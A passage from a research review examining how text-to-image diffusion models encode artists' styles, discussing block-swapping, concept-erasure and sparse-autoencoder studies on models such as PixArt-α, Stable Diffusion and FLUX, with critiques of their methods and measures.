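Here a is the attention weight in head h, v is the token's value vector, and W_o is the matrix that converts the head's output into a change to the image vector. The result is the length of the vector that the token adds at that position, so unlike a plain attention weight, it also reflects the value vector's size. The researchers averaged it over positions, prompts and seeds, selected the K highest-ranked blocks, which didn't have to be adjacent, and gave those blocks a prompt with "a painting" in place of the artist. They scored the pictures with CSD because they considered CLIP less reliable for style.

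Four of the 28 blocks in PixArt-α were enough to remove the style of about 80 per cent of the artists. Removing Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. The style of Patrick Caulfield, a British painter who used flat colours and black outlines, disappeared with very few blocks.

Some of the styles in the 80 per cent may seem to depend on four blocks only because there was hardly any style to remove. Zarei and colleagues counted a style as removed when the swap had about the same effect as leaving the artist's name out of the prompt. A name that has little effect to begin with is close to meeting that test before any swap, and a list of 1,108 artists probably includes many such names.

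The same problem affects their explanation for the differences. They grouped the artists by number of blocks and used GPT-4o to assess whether the groups matched known features of the artists' styles. Its output was that abstract, simple styles needed few blocks and detailed, textured ones needed many. That is plausible, but they didn't check it against independent descriptions of the styles, and the number of blocks might instead increase with the strength of the name's effect. Comparing artists with abstract and detailed styles whose names change pictures by the same amount would separate the two explanations.

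They also compared their ranking with a search that, more like LocoGen's, tried every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered the average CSD score from 0.848 to 0.767, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. The ranking was about 28 times faster but missed a better set of blocks, so a name's contribution at a block is only an approximate guide to how much the style depends on that block. Neither method tried all 376,740 possible sets of six, so there may be a better set whose blocks aren't all adjacent.

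The swap is also harder to interpret in FLUX. The researchers ran the model once with each prompt and copied the text vectors for the chosen blocks from the run without the artist's name. But FLUX's text vectors take in information from the picture, so the copies may carry information from a picture that was never in the artist's style. If the style fades after the swap, the cause may be that information as well as the missing name.

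Van Gogh's name had to be removed from about twelve of 28 blocks in PixArt-α, compared with two of 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Part of that difference may come from different standards of success. Zarei and colleagues required the picture to look about as it would without the name, whereas in most of the human ratings for LocoGen, the style was weaker but still present.

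## The view that an artist's style is spread across the network

Twelve of 28 blocks is hard to call a few layers. A painter's style may instead come from small contributions by many parts of the network. Different painters' styles may also depend on the same parts. If the weights that help produce Van Gogh's strokes also help produce Cézanne's, changing one painter's style will affect the other's.

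Most of the evidence for this view comes from concept erasure, which changes a model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as one artist's style. Its main purpose is to protect artists and block harmful pictures, but it also helps researchers study mechanisms. An erased model differs from the original in a known way, so researchers can check which of the changes matter and what else they affect.

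### What erasure changes

Erasure usually replaces the concept with something else. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, give the example of replacing "Monet style" with "impressionism". Of the 11 methods they compared, some rewrite weights with a formula, while others retrain part of the network or attach small extra modules.

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, divide most methods that change a model's weights into two families. Output-based methods retrain the denoiser to treat the erased concept e like a replacement a, for example "a painting". In simplified notation, they minimise

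$$\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,t,\tau(e))-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,\tau(a))\rVert^2+\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,t,\tau(p))-\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t,t,\tau(p))\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the new model's noise estimate for "Van Gogh" match the old model's estimate for "a painting". The second keeps the estimate the same for a concept p that the model should keep. Training typically takes thousands of steps because it has to cover latents with different amounts of noise.

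Attention-based methods change only the matrices that turn text vectors into keys or values in cross-attention. If W′ is such a matrix before the edit and W is the same matrix afterwards, they minimise

$$\sum_e\lVert W\tau(e)-W'\tau(a)\rVert^2+\sum_p\lVert W\tau(p)-W'\tau(p)\rVert^2$$

No latents appear here, so the edit is much faster and sometimes has a one-step solution, like the earlier edit to the text encoder.

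In both families, the second term directly protects only the concepts on a list, and nobody can list every concept a model has learned. For an attention-based edit, the damage to an unlisted concept depends on how much its text vector overlaps with the erased one. If the vector for "Cézanne" has an overlap of 0.6 with the vector for "Van Gogh", an edit without protection gives Cézanne's name roughly 60 per cent of the change intended for Van Gogh's. Pham and colleagues describe the same problem with "man" and "woman", whose embeddings overlap so strongly that erasing one harms the other.

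Side effects are therefore evidence that two concepts share something, but they don't show whether the shared thing is a direction in the text vectors or a set of weights in the image network.

### Swapping in one layer at a time

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, measured how the effect of an erasure is spread across a model's cross-attention layers. They made the erased models with *SPEED* (2025), an attention-based method. An erasure counted as successful if CLIP recognised the target in fewer than 3 of 100 pictures. The final set had 73 artists, 100 objects and 100 celebrities.

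For each concept, they took the original model and replaced one of its 16 cross-attention layers with the same layer from the erased model. They then measured how much less strongly the concept appeared. For concept c and layer u, the effect is

$$E_{c,u}=R_c(M_{\text{ori}})-R_c(M_u)$$

where R is the score for the concept, M_ori is the original model and M_u is the model with one layer replaced. The score was CLIP for artists and objects, and a face-recognition system for celebrities. The researchers set negative effects to zero and divided each remaining effect by the total, which gives each layer a share p. Their measure of dispersion is

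$$N(c)=\frac{1}{16\sum_{u=1}^{16}p_{c,u}^2}$$

If eight layers contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, each of the eight has a share of 1/8. The squares of the shares add up to 1/8, and N is 0.5. Multiplying N by 16 gives 8, the number of contributing layers, so the product can serve as an effective number of layers even when the shares are unequal.

| | Artist styles | Objects | Celebrities |
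|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion N | 0.702 | 0.635 | 0.229 |
| Effective number of layers, out of 16 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Share of the strongest layer | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.724 |
| Share of the three strongest | 0.484 | 0.539 | 0.836 |
| Share of the five strongest | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.893 |

Zhang and colleagues also replaced several layers at once, starting with the strongest, and compared the result with replacing all 16. As they replaced more layers, an artist's style weakened more slowly than the other concepts did, and its suppression approached the full effect only when many layers had been replaced. They conclude that a style isn't a compact, localised unit the way an ordinary object is.

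### How strong is the contrast?

The table supports only half of that conclusion. Styles do look spread out, with an effective number of 11.2 layers out of 16, but objects look almost as spread out, at 10.2. The study reports no test of whether this difference could be due to chance. The objects are also a mixed group, from "toothbrush" and "corgi" to Spider-Man and categories as broad as "machine" and "clothing".

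The difference between styles and celebrities is much larger, but styles are scored by CLIP similarity, which changes gradually, and celebrities by a face recogniser, which may change abruptly. Suppose three layers account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a likeness, and the recogniser fails once 40 per cent of the likeness is gone. If each layer is swapped alone, only the strongest makes the recogniser fail, so it gets all the credit. A gradual score would give it half. Scoring all three groups with the same kind of measure would show how much of the difference is real.

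N also measures how evenly the effects are distributed, not how large they are. If every swap lowered the score by the same tiny amount, N would be 1. The individual effects may well be small here. In a separate test on seven artists, the complete SPEED edit lowered the CLIP score for style by only 2.55 points. If the effects were additive, the strongest layer would account for about 0.5 points, and the eleven weakest for less than 0.1 each.

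Chance can produce differences of that size. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026), which presents a method for suppressing concepts during image generation, reports that with nothing suppressed, FLUX's CLIP scores averaged over 80 pictures had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.62 points between random seeds. Using the same seeds before and after a swap removes part of this variation, but the rest could still make weak layers appear to contribute, because positive errors count and negative ones are set to zero.

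Some of the table's figures are also hard to reconcile. An artist whose shares matched the average shares could have at most 9.3 effective layers, and the corresponding limits are 7.8 for objects and 1.9 for celebrities. All three limits are well below the reported average numbers of effective layers. Either concepts within each group differ a great deal, or the rows summarise the data differently, such as with a median in one and a mean in another.

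### Where the edit acts

Even a precise measurement would describe how SPEED erases a style more directly than how the model produces it. SPEED edits only the value matrices in the cross-attention layers, which its developers found sufficient. The analysis therefore can't show how much the text encoder, the self-attention layers or the residual layers contribute to a style. The U-Net also receives the artist's name separately at each cross-attention layer, so an edit has to act at many of these layers to block the name. This may partly explain a wide spread of effects.

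The result of swapping components between an edited model and the original depends heavily on the choice of edit. The earlier edit changed only one matrix in the text encoder, so swapping would assign the entire effect to that matrix, regardless of how widely the style is spread across the network.

CAPE, a method Zhang and colleagues propose for protecting artists, gives another reason to look beyond the 16 cross-attention layers. It estimates 15 directions in the U-Net's activations that are associated with a style across different subjects, then weakens them in the keys and values of self-attention. In the paper's examples, this reduced an artist's typical strokes and textures while preserving most of the scene. Weakening these directions lowered the CLIP score for style by 2.7 points, but weakening 15 random directions lowered it by 1.7, so much of the drop doesn't depend on finding the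 right directions. The remaining 1-point difference is modest evidence that self-attention also carries information about style.

LocoGen's partial success with two layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits this view reasonably well, since the three strongest layers in the swapping study accounted for just under half of the total. Zhang and colleagues don't report which layers were strongest, so it isn't known whether LocoGen's two are among them.

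The results may also be specific to older models. *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that in SDXL, the usual formula-based edits frequently fail, and concentrating the changes in fewer cross-attention weights is critical for erasing concepts. This makes it less clear that a widely spread effect needs a widely spread edit.

*Obliviate* (2026) points out that an artistic style, unlike an object, covers the entire canvas. This does not show that the style is spread across the network, because one layer can write to every position on the image grid and could produce the style alone. Conversely, many layers could contribute to a single face.

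### Blocking a style or destroying it

A model that no longer responds to "Van Gogh" after erasure may have lost the ability to paint like him, or only the link from his name to that ability. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. With removal, the model becomes much less likely to produce the concept, whatever the circumstances. The prompt may still lead towards the concept, so the model produces something similar that it can still generate. With avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model towards the concept, but most of what the model learned about it may be intact.

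Researchers tested seven methods of erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. All seven worked by the usual standard, since a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4 per cent of the pictures generated from prompts that named it. In further tests, UCE, an attention-based edit, and ESD, which retrains the denoiser, behaved more like avoidance, while gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, behaved more like removal.

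Gradient ascent often replaced the missing concept with one consistent alternative, while ESD produced more varied pictures. Lu and colleagues admit that this test can misclassify a method, since avoidance can also lead to a consistent alternative. A suppressed style can remain in the model, and prompts without the artist's name can still evoke it.

More thorough removal generally did more harm to other concepts. A classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75 per cent of pictures after UCE but in only 52 per cent after gradient ascent. The shared-weights version of the view predicts this, because destroying weights that serve many concepts should damage all of them. But gradient ascent is imprecise and might damage unrelated concepts even if their weights were mostly separate. Most of the test concepts were objects, and the main results average them with the styles, so these results provide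 little evidence about artists in particular.

Lu and colleagues didn't test SPEED, but it edits the same part of the network as UCE, so it probably also works mainly by avoidance. If so, the dispersion of 0.702 describes how many of the places where the prompt enters the network have to be edited to block Van Gogh's name. It doesn't show how many parts of the network would produce his brushstrokes if the name weren't blocked.

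### Damage to other styles

A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues looked at what else changes when a concept is erased. For each of 50 artists and 50 objects, they wrote 24 prompts for other concepts, eight each at near, middle and far distances from the target. They compared the pictures before and after the erasure and combined the change in content with the change in style. They measured style once with CSD and once with texture statistics from VGG-19, an older image classifier.

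If the damage were unrelated to distance, each group of prompts would have a third of it. Under the CSD measure, near concepts had 34.5 per cent of the damage and far concepts 32.5 per cent after an artist was erased, compared with 39.4 and 29.4 per cent after an object was erased. The difference was clearer among the eight most damaged concepts. On average, about 3.0 of these were near concepts when an artist was erased and 3.7 when an object was erased, while chance would give 2.7. Texture statistics gave similar results.

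Erasing an artist therefore seems to damage the output for other prompts almost regardless of their distance from that artist. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that a short list of protected neighbours can't cover everything at risk. However, "far" means different things in the two groups. The far prompts for the Art Nouveau designer Alphonse Mucha include "pop art screenprint" and "retro pop poster", while those for an apple include "grasshopper" and "ladybug". In the lists published for five artists, every prompt describes some kind of art, so even the far ones have something important in common with the target. Adding prompts such as "a photograph of a toothbrush" would show whether the damage extends beyond art.

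The percentages also don't show the total amount of damage. If an erasure hardly affects other concepts, the test mostly measures small random differences between pictures, which would be similar at every distance. A weak side effect could therefore look widespread.

Other studies do find damage to artists similar to the one erased. In *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), erasing Edgar Degas significantly changed pictures made with the name of Mary Cassatt, a fellow Impressionist. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), by contrast, presents example pictures in which the styles of Picasso, Monet and Matisse survive the erasure of Van Gogh. Both results can be right because they involve different artists and methods.

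Comparing erasure methods on the same target helps show how much of the damage comes from the method. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested a modified erasure procedure on ten styles, including Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Applied to one existing method, the modification improved removal of the target by about four percentage points and preservation of other styles and of objects by two to three points. Some of the original damage was therefore not an unavoidable result of how the model represents styles.

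Konovalova and colleagues report a larger contrast in the fast version of FLUX, using GPT-4o to judge whether each picture was in the named artist's style. With the original model, 80 per cent of the Van Gogh pictures were judged to be in his style, as were 85 per cent of the pictures for four other artists in theirs. UCE reduced these figures to 23 and 75 per cent, and SHIFT reduced them to 20 and 81 per cent. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, UCE erased less of the target style than SHIFT and did more damage to the comparison styles. McKernan's style was still recognised in 62 per cent of the target pictures after UCE and 30 per cent after SHIFT. Recognition of the comparison styles fell from 86 per cent to 64 per cent with UCE and 75 per cent with SHIFT.

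(In the full version of FLUX.1, pictures passed as Van Gogh 68 per cent of the time before any erasure. In Frochte's test of the same model, he was hardly ever the best match. A yes-or-no question is a far easier test to pass, so these judgements may miss a good deal of damage to fine distinctions between painters.)

### Crowding among the names

Konovalova and colleagues suggest that it is hard to erase one artist without affecting others because artist styles are densely packed in embedding space, so a target style correlates weakly with many unrelated prompts. SHIFT sets the strength of its suppression by comparing CLIP's single vector for the prompt with CLIP's vector for the target. For styles, the researchers added a cut-off so that SHIFT does nothing when the similarity is below 0.2. This keeps the suppression of Van Gogh from affecting a prompt for Caravaggio.

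The remark explains the cut-off, but it isn't a measured result. The study reports the angles between its directions for several harmful concepts and objects, but not between its directions for different artists. It would be easy to check the remark by comparing the vectors for a few hundred artists' names with those for a few hundred animals.

If artists' names are crowded together in the text encoder, that can explain some of the damage without styles being spread across the image network. An edit aimed at "Degas" would also change the response to "Cassatt" because the two names have similar vectors, even if the network used entirely separate weights to produce their pictures. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tries to reduce this overlap by choosing a direction that matters less to the concepts being kept. This can help only to the extent that the target differs from its neighbours.

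Researchers could help separate the two explanations by erasing one artist at a time and plotting the damage to every other artist against the similarity of their name vectors. If that similarity accounts for nearly all the damage, the overlap between artists is mostly in the text vectors. If erasing Degas changes Cassatt's pictures much more than the similarity of their name vectors would predict, the two painters probably share something in the image network, perhaps a way of rendering soft pastel or a preference for cropped figures.

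## The view that a name combines reusable visual features

On this view, an artist's name activates a mixture of visual features, and no unit of the model is specific to one artist. Other names and ordinary words activate many of the same features in different proportions. "Degas" and "Cassatt" might both activate a feature for soft pastel, in which case neither name would need its own mechanism for it. "Van Gogh" might activate features for thick paint, curling strokes, strong blues and yellows, and open fields. "Impasto" would also activate the feature for thick paint, and "wheat" would also activate the one for open fields.

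This view would explain several of the facts. Painters from the same tradition would share most of their features, so a name that activates only the shared ones would produce the tradition's style but not the artist's own. A second name would change a picture less than the first because some of the second name's features would already be active. Cypresses would be one more feature in the combination. The view is compatible with the previous ones, since a feature can depend on a few layers or on many.

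If a name combines reusable visual features, switching off the feature for curling strokes should straighten the strokes in Van Gogh-style images without changing the palette. It should have the same effect on images prompted with any other artist's name that activates the feature. These results would not be expected if the model had a single unit used only for Van Gogh.

### A concept as a weighted sum of words

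Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, looked for such mixtures in the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Their method, Conceptor, replaces a word in the prompt with a weighted sum of other words' vectors:

$$w^*=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i w_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0$$

Each w_i is one token's vector in the text encoder's lookup table, and α_i is its weight. The sum uses 50 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

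To find the weights for "painter", the researchers generate 100 pictures from that word and add noise to them. They then train a small network to assign each token a weight based on its vector. The training favors weights that make the weighted sum of the vectors, when put into the prompt in place of "painter", help the unchanged image model estimate the noise. A second loss term encourages the top 50 tokens to account for nearly all of the sum.

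Some of the results are names, such as Obama, Trump, Biden and other American presidents for "president", and Schubert, Beethoven and Chopin for "composer". Others depend on visual resemblance, such as a snake that combines "twisted" and "gecko".

Conceptor can also explain a single picture. It removes the 50 tokens one at a time, generates the picture again from the same seed, and discards any token whose removal leaves the picture almost unchanged, as measured by CLIP. For 67 of 100 pictures of "painter", the tokens that remained included at least one famous artist's name, although the prompt hadn't mentioned any artist. Without those names, the painting shown in the picture changed completely or disappeared.

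The figure of 67 probably reflects painters as a group more than any one of them. Weights depend on token vectors, so if "Monet" is useful, a painter's name with a similar vector will tend to get a high weight too. If two names are interchangeable in a picture, the procedure drops the first one it tries and keeps the second. It also uses only the 5,000 tokens closest to the average training picture, as measured by CLIP, which may favour painters' names when the pictures contain paintings.

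The weighted sum is also a different vector from the one for "painter". Across the 188 concepts in the study, the model removed noise from the concepts' pictures better when given the sums than when given the original words. A sum of names can therefore produce the same kind of picture as "painter", but this doesn't show that the model breaks "painter" down into those names.

Chefer and colleagues can reply that the imitation is close. FID, a measure of distance between sets of pictures where lower means more alike, was 9.8 between pictures made from the sums and the model's own pictures, compared with 7.1 between two sets of the model's own pictures. The decompositions were also fairly stable: with different training pictures and starting weights, about eight of the top ten tokens stayed the same for concrete concepts and about seven for abstract ones.

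### Can names explain names?

None of the 188 concepts is an artist's name, although a few refer to art movements, such as "Cubist Bustling Market". If Conceptor decomposed "Monet" into "Impressionism", "lilies" and "Renoir", it would partly explain one artist's name by another, and the effect of "Renoir" would still need explaining. A dictionary has the same problem because it defines every word by other words.

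Such a result could still be useful, because it would let us make predictions. If "Levitan" came out as a mixture of "birch", "river" and "dusk", lowering the weight of "birch" should remove the trees and leave the evening light. Chefer and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. In their professor example, the token "nerdy" controlled his baldness, glasses and suit, and the library behind him.

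That example also shows why words make poor basic units. One token controlled four visible things, and a token's effect can depend on the rest of the mixture. By itself, "link" produces the video game character Link, but in the mixture for "bridge" it connects the two sides. The vocabulary also has far more tokens than a vector has numbers, which means that many different sums of tokens give exactly the same vector. The training procedure finds one of these sums, and a different procedure might find another.

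### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for the units in the model's activations instead of its vocabulary. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. In the version that Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use, the calculation is

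$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here x is the activation at one position in the picture, in one layer of the image network. The encoder matrix gives every feature in the dictionary a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction. The decoder scales each direction by its feature's score and adds up the results. The vector b is a learned offset. Training adjusts both matrices and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x.

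In an invented example, the activation has three numbers, (3, 2, 0.5), and the dictionary has four features:

| Feature | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Thick paint | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Blue and yellow | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Soft outlines | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| Dots of colour | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0 (−1.4 before ReLU) |

The offset is zero, and each score is the dot product of the activation and the direction. With k = 2, the autoencoder keeps the first two features and reconstructs the activation as (3, 2, 0), so it misses the 0.5. A researcher can switch off thick paint by subtracting 3 × (1, 0, 0) from the original activation. This leaves (0, 2, 0.5), which still includes the 0.5 that the autoencoder missed.

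Real dictionaries are much larger. One for SDXL represents activations of 1,280 numbers with 10,240 features, of which 20 are active at a time. Researchers want more features than numbers because they suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

If this view is right, the lists of active features for "Monet" and "Van Gogh" should overlap, and each feature should have a recognisable effect on the picture. But the autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input, without reference to words or styles, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

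### Features in the text encoder

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the next-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. To apply a feature, they added its direction to the encoded prompt and steered the other half of the guidance calculation away from that direction.

To label the features, they first kept only those that responded to nouns, adjectives and adverbs in captions from the MS-COCO dataset, about a tenth of the dictionary. They then generated pictures with and without each feature, and a vision-language model listed the differences. The labels include "neon", "elderly", "blonde hair", "abstract art" and "anime". All the style labels they show are general. MS-COCO captions mostly describe everyday photographs, so the first step may have removed features that respond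 to artists' names.

They used CLIP to check 100 pairs of prompts and labels. Steered pictures had an average similarity of 0.216 to the original prompt and 0.228 to the same prompt with the feature's label added. This suggests that the pictures gained the labelled attribute. Comparing the unsteered pictures with the longer prompt would make the evidence stronger, because adding a word might raise the score for any picture.

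Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has three text encoders, was much harder to steer, and many of its features had no clear meaning. The method may therefore depend on a single CLIP encoder, as causal tracing did.

### When style appears

A feature of the image network can also have different effects at different steps of generation. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4, at three blocks of the U-Net.

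The features at the first step already indicated roughly where objects would end up, before the model's estimate of the picture showed anything recognisable. Predicted outlines of the objects overlapped with the final ones by about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. By the middle step, the layout was mostly settled.

The researchers then changed features in the middle block during different parts of generation:

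| Part of generation | Moving an object to one corner | Adding a style feature everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 per cent | Worked | Changed the layout without giving the intended style |
| Next 40 per cent | Failed, with some distortion | Changed the style and kept the layout |
| Last 20 per cent | Failed | Changed only small details of texture |

The objects were a bee, a book and a dog. The style features had general labels (cartoon, paintings, and sea and sand), so artists' names might follow a different schedule.

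The first row of the table may exaggerate the contrast for style. Each step has its own dictionary, so a "cartoon" feature from the middle step has no exact counterpart at the first. Tinaz and colleagues chose the features whose word labels were most similar. If the features they chose for the early stage were poor matches, adding them would not produce a cartoon even if style could already be changed.

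Still, the result could explain how an artist's name affects both layout and brushwork. The name's value vectors, which are the same at every step in Stable Diffusion 1, could influence the layout early, while the picture is mostly noise, and the brushwork later, once objects have formed. The LocoGen experiments withheld the name at every step, so they couldn't separate the two effects.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, deal with the problem of matching features between steps by training one dictionary on the whole sequence. They record the activation at one position in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six times during generation. Much of each activation is predictable from the one before, so they subtract the prediction:

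$$r_t=a_t-(W_t\,a_{t-1}+b_t)$$

Suppose an activation is a single number that goes from 2.0 to 1.7, and the predictor multiplies the previous value by 0.8. It predicts 1.6, so the remainder r is 0.1. The autoencoder receives the first activation and the five remainders and represents them all with one set of feature scores. Each feature then has its own time course, and the dictionary no longer has to represent what each step carries over from the previous one.

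Their features explained 31 per cent of the variation in these remainders, compared with 18 per cent for an autoencoder trained on the unprocessed sequence. They were worse at reconstructing the activations themselves, scoring 47 per cent against 58. When the researchers switched the prompt partway through generation, the features that changed most indicated when the switch had happened. The method was designed to study timing in general, but it would also suit studying a switch from one artist's name to another.

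### Features in FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained autoencoders on the fast version of FLUX.1, mainly on image activations from near the end of its first 19 blocks. They found a feature for anime, again a general style. Adding it had the expected effect on a picture made from the prompt "A cartoon" but no effect on one made from "A person".

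They suggest that a feature works only in pictures that are already related to it. If so, a feature doesn't add the same thing to every mixture. A feature for flat colour, for example, might work only when the network is already making a painting. An artist's name could then first turn the picture into a painting and then select the kind of painting.

### Switching off one feature per style

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest numbers on styles. They studied SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two models that generate a picture in one step. For each of ten styles, they chose the dictionary feature most closely associated with it and reduced that feature's score during generation. Only one style, Van Gogh, was an artist's name. The others were Blossom Season, Comic Etch, Mosaic, Neon Lines, Pencil Drawing, Pop Art, Red Blue Ink, Ukiyo-e and Watercolor.

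The test used eight subjects and five random seeds for each style, giving 40 pictures per style. The control repeated the test with a feature that didn't match the style. The prompt and starting noise stayed the same throughout.

| Model | Suppression with the matching feature | Suppression with a mismatched feature |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 53.8% | 3.5% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 44.0% | 1.2% |

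The matching feature therefore has a fairly specific effect, although the style often remains, and the results varied a lot between styles. The researchers kept only the styles that classifiers they had trained could identify reliably. Many artists' styles would probably have failed that requirement.

The control is weaker than it looks because a feature for mosaics may be nearly inactive in a Van Gogh picture, and reducing a score that is already near zero changes little. A stricter control would reduce a feature that is as active as the chosen one but unrelated to the style. If that also made the classifier fail, much of the suppression could come from disturbing the picture.

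It is also debatable whether the result supports the view. A single feature that suppresses Van Gogh and leaves the other nine styles alone looks more like a unit specific to Van Gogh than part of a shared mixture. But the reported settings had to preserve the other styles and the subjects. That requirement is reasonable for a method of controlling a model, but it favours features that the styles don't share. If a "curling strokes" feature also mattered for Ukiyo-e waves, suppressing it would have damaged both styles, and the setting might have been rejected.

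The classifier also can't show whether the feature controls the whole style or only part of it. If a Van Gogh picture loses its blue and yellow palette but keeps its strokes, the classifier may no longer label it a Van Gogh. The score then rises just as it would if the whole style were gone.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing the idea of separate features. In 1,000 test cases, Xu and colleagues selected single features to change one property of an object, such as turning a dress red or a table wooden. They compared each feature with a direction computed from the difference between a run with the original prompt and one with the target prompt. With the best dictionary on SANA-Sprint, a single feature produced 86 per cent of that direction's gain in similarity to the requested description. Colours and patterns were fairly easy to change, and shapes were harder. This kind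 of feature may therefore capture palette and surface texture, which are large parts of what people call style, better than an artist's way of drawing a figure.

### Styles that need many features

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) used the 10,240-feature dictionary for SDXL mentioned above. The dictionary covers four attention blocks and all 50 steps, so a feature remains the same feature across blocks and steps.

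To find the features for a concept, they compare prompts that contain it with matching prompts that don't. Within each block, the score of feature j is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(p_j^{\text{with}}(t)-p_j^{\text{without}}(t)\big)$$

where p is the feature's share of the block's total activation at step t, with or without the concept in the prompt, and n is the number of steps compared. If a feature has 3 per cent of a block's total activation when the prompt mentions Monet and 1 per cent when it doesn't, its score is 0.02. The method skips features that are active for more than 90 per cent of ordinary prompts and suppresses the ten with the highest scores in each block.

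This worked for most of the 16 concepts in a set of examples, but styles were harder. Lei and Yao tested two artists' names, Monet and Van Gogh, as well as cyberpunk, ukiyo-e and watercolour. Suppressing 50 features per block instead of ten weakened the styles but didn't remove them. They conclude that colour, light, texture, outlines and composition each carry part of a style, so no short list of features covers it. This agrees with the layer-swapping results, in which artists' styles had high dispersion. However, the evidence consists of example pictures without scores.

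The suppression was also stronger than switching features off. At the setting for general concepts, the method subtracts up to ten times a feature's contribution, subject to a limit on the total change. If a style remains after that, much of it probably comes from features outside the list, layers outside the four blocks, or activity that the dictionary doesn't capture. The dictionary leaves about 40 per cent of the variation in the blocks' output unexplained.

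In a further test, Lei and Yao generated pictures from the same prompts they had used to find the features, and all five styles became weaker. Monet's gave way to a neutral look, and most of Van Gogh's characteristic patterns disappeared. Lei and Yao take this to mean that styles can be erased and that the difficulty is finding the right features. It may also mean that the mixture changes with the scene, so the features that make a wheatfield look like a Van Gogh may only partly overlap with those that do so for a café.

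The study's best evidence of reuse concerns animals. Feature 6223 is among the top ten for horses, cats and dogs, and its average activation is ten to a hundred times lower for the other concepts. It responds to the animal's body, whatever the species or pose. A comparable finding for painters would be a feature that ranks high for both Monet and Van Gogh and responds to, say, broken brushwork. Comparing the ranked lists for the two names would show whether such a feature exists.

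Lei and Yao also found that the features for a concept change during generation. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between the top five features and those of the first step fell from 0.75 to 0.49. That block's share of the activity generally fell too, while later blocks became more important. If this is also true of artists, the mix of features behind a name would vary with the step as well as the scene, so no single list of features would describe it.

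### How much depends on the dictionary

The features an autoencoder finds depend on how researchers train it. Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of the features never became active without a step to even out the scale of FLUX's activations, compared with under 30 per cent when they included it. They also tried ITDA, which builds its dictionary from actual activations instead of learned directions. On manual inspection, the ITDA features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The two methods could therefore break Van Gogh's style into different features.

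Xu and colleagues compared 150 autoencoders and found similar problems. One autoencoder's reconstruction explained 99.97 per cent of the variation in its layer, but the autoencoder used only 1.5 per cent of its features. In another case, subtracting the average activation before training raised the number of features with enough example pictures from 3,661 to 15,754. So a good reconstruction isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own units, and the number of features found in a style depends partly on the settings.

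The researchers can reply that some results hold across dictionaries. Xu and colleagues tested 15 dictionaries for each model and found that, with every one, a single feature moved pictures towards the requested description on average. But their method made a positive result much easier to get, because they tried the feature at ten strengths for each picture and kept the best, and because the same vision model, SigLIP 2, chose the features and scored the pictures.

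SharedSAE's lists were also fairly stable for eight objects. Two halves of the prompts shared about nine of their top ten features on average, and different random seeds shared about seven. But these tests all used one dictionary, so they don't show whether training another would give the same features.

### Labels come afterwards

Even a stable feature can have the wrong label. A feature labelled "Van Gogh" might respond to any swirl, including one in a cup of coffee. Shabalin and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description predicted which new pictures activated it. They warn that the procedure may still pick up simple properties such as colour.

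Tinaz and colleagues matched features to the outlines of detected objects instead of using written descriptions. This reduces guesswork but gives brushwork no natural label, since a detector wouldn't outline a brushstroke. They chose their style features partly by looking at the pictures that activated each feature most.

Xu and colleagues represent each feature by the 64 image patches that activate it most, and compare the average of the patches' embeddings with the text of a request. Anyone can look at the patches and disagree with the match. This is probably the best of the replies on labels. However, a small patch can show a stroke or a colour, but not how an artist arranges a scene.

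### Does the name use the feature?

If adding an "anime" direction makes a picture look like anime, the network can respond to that direction, but the word "anime" may not normally work by activating it.

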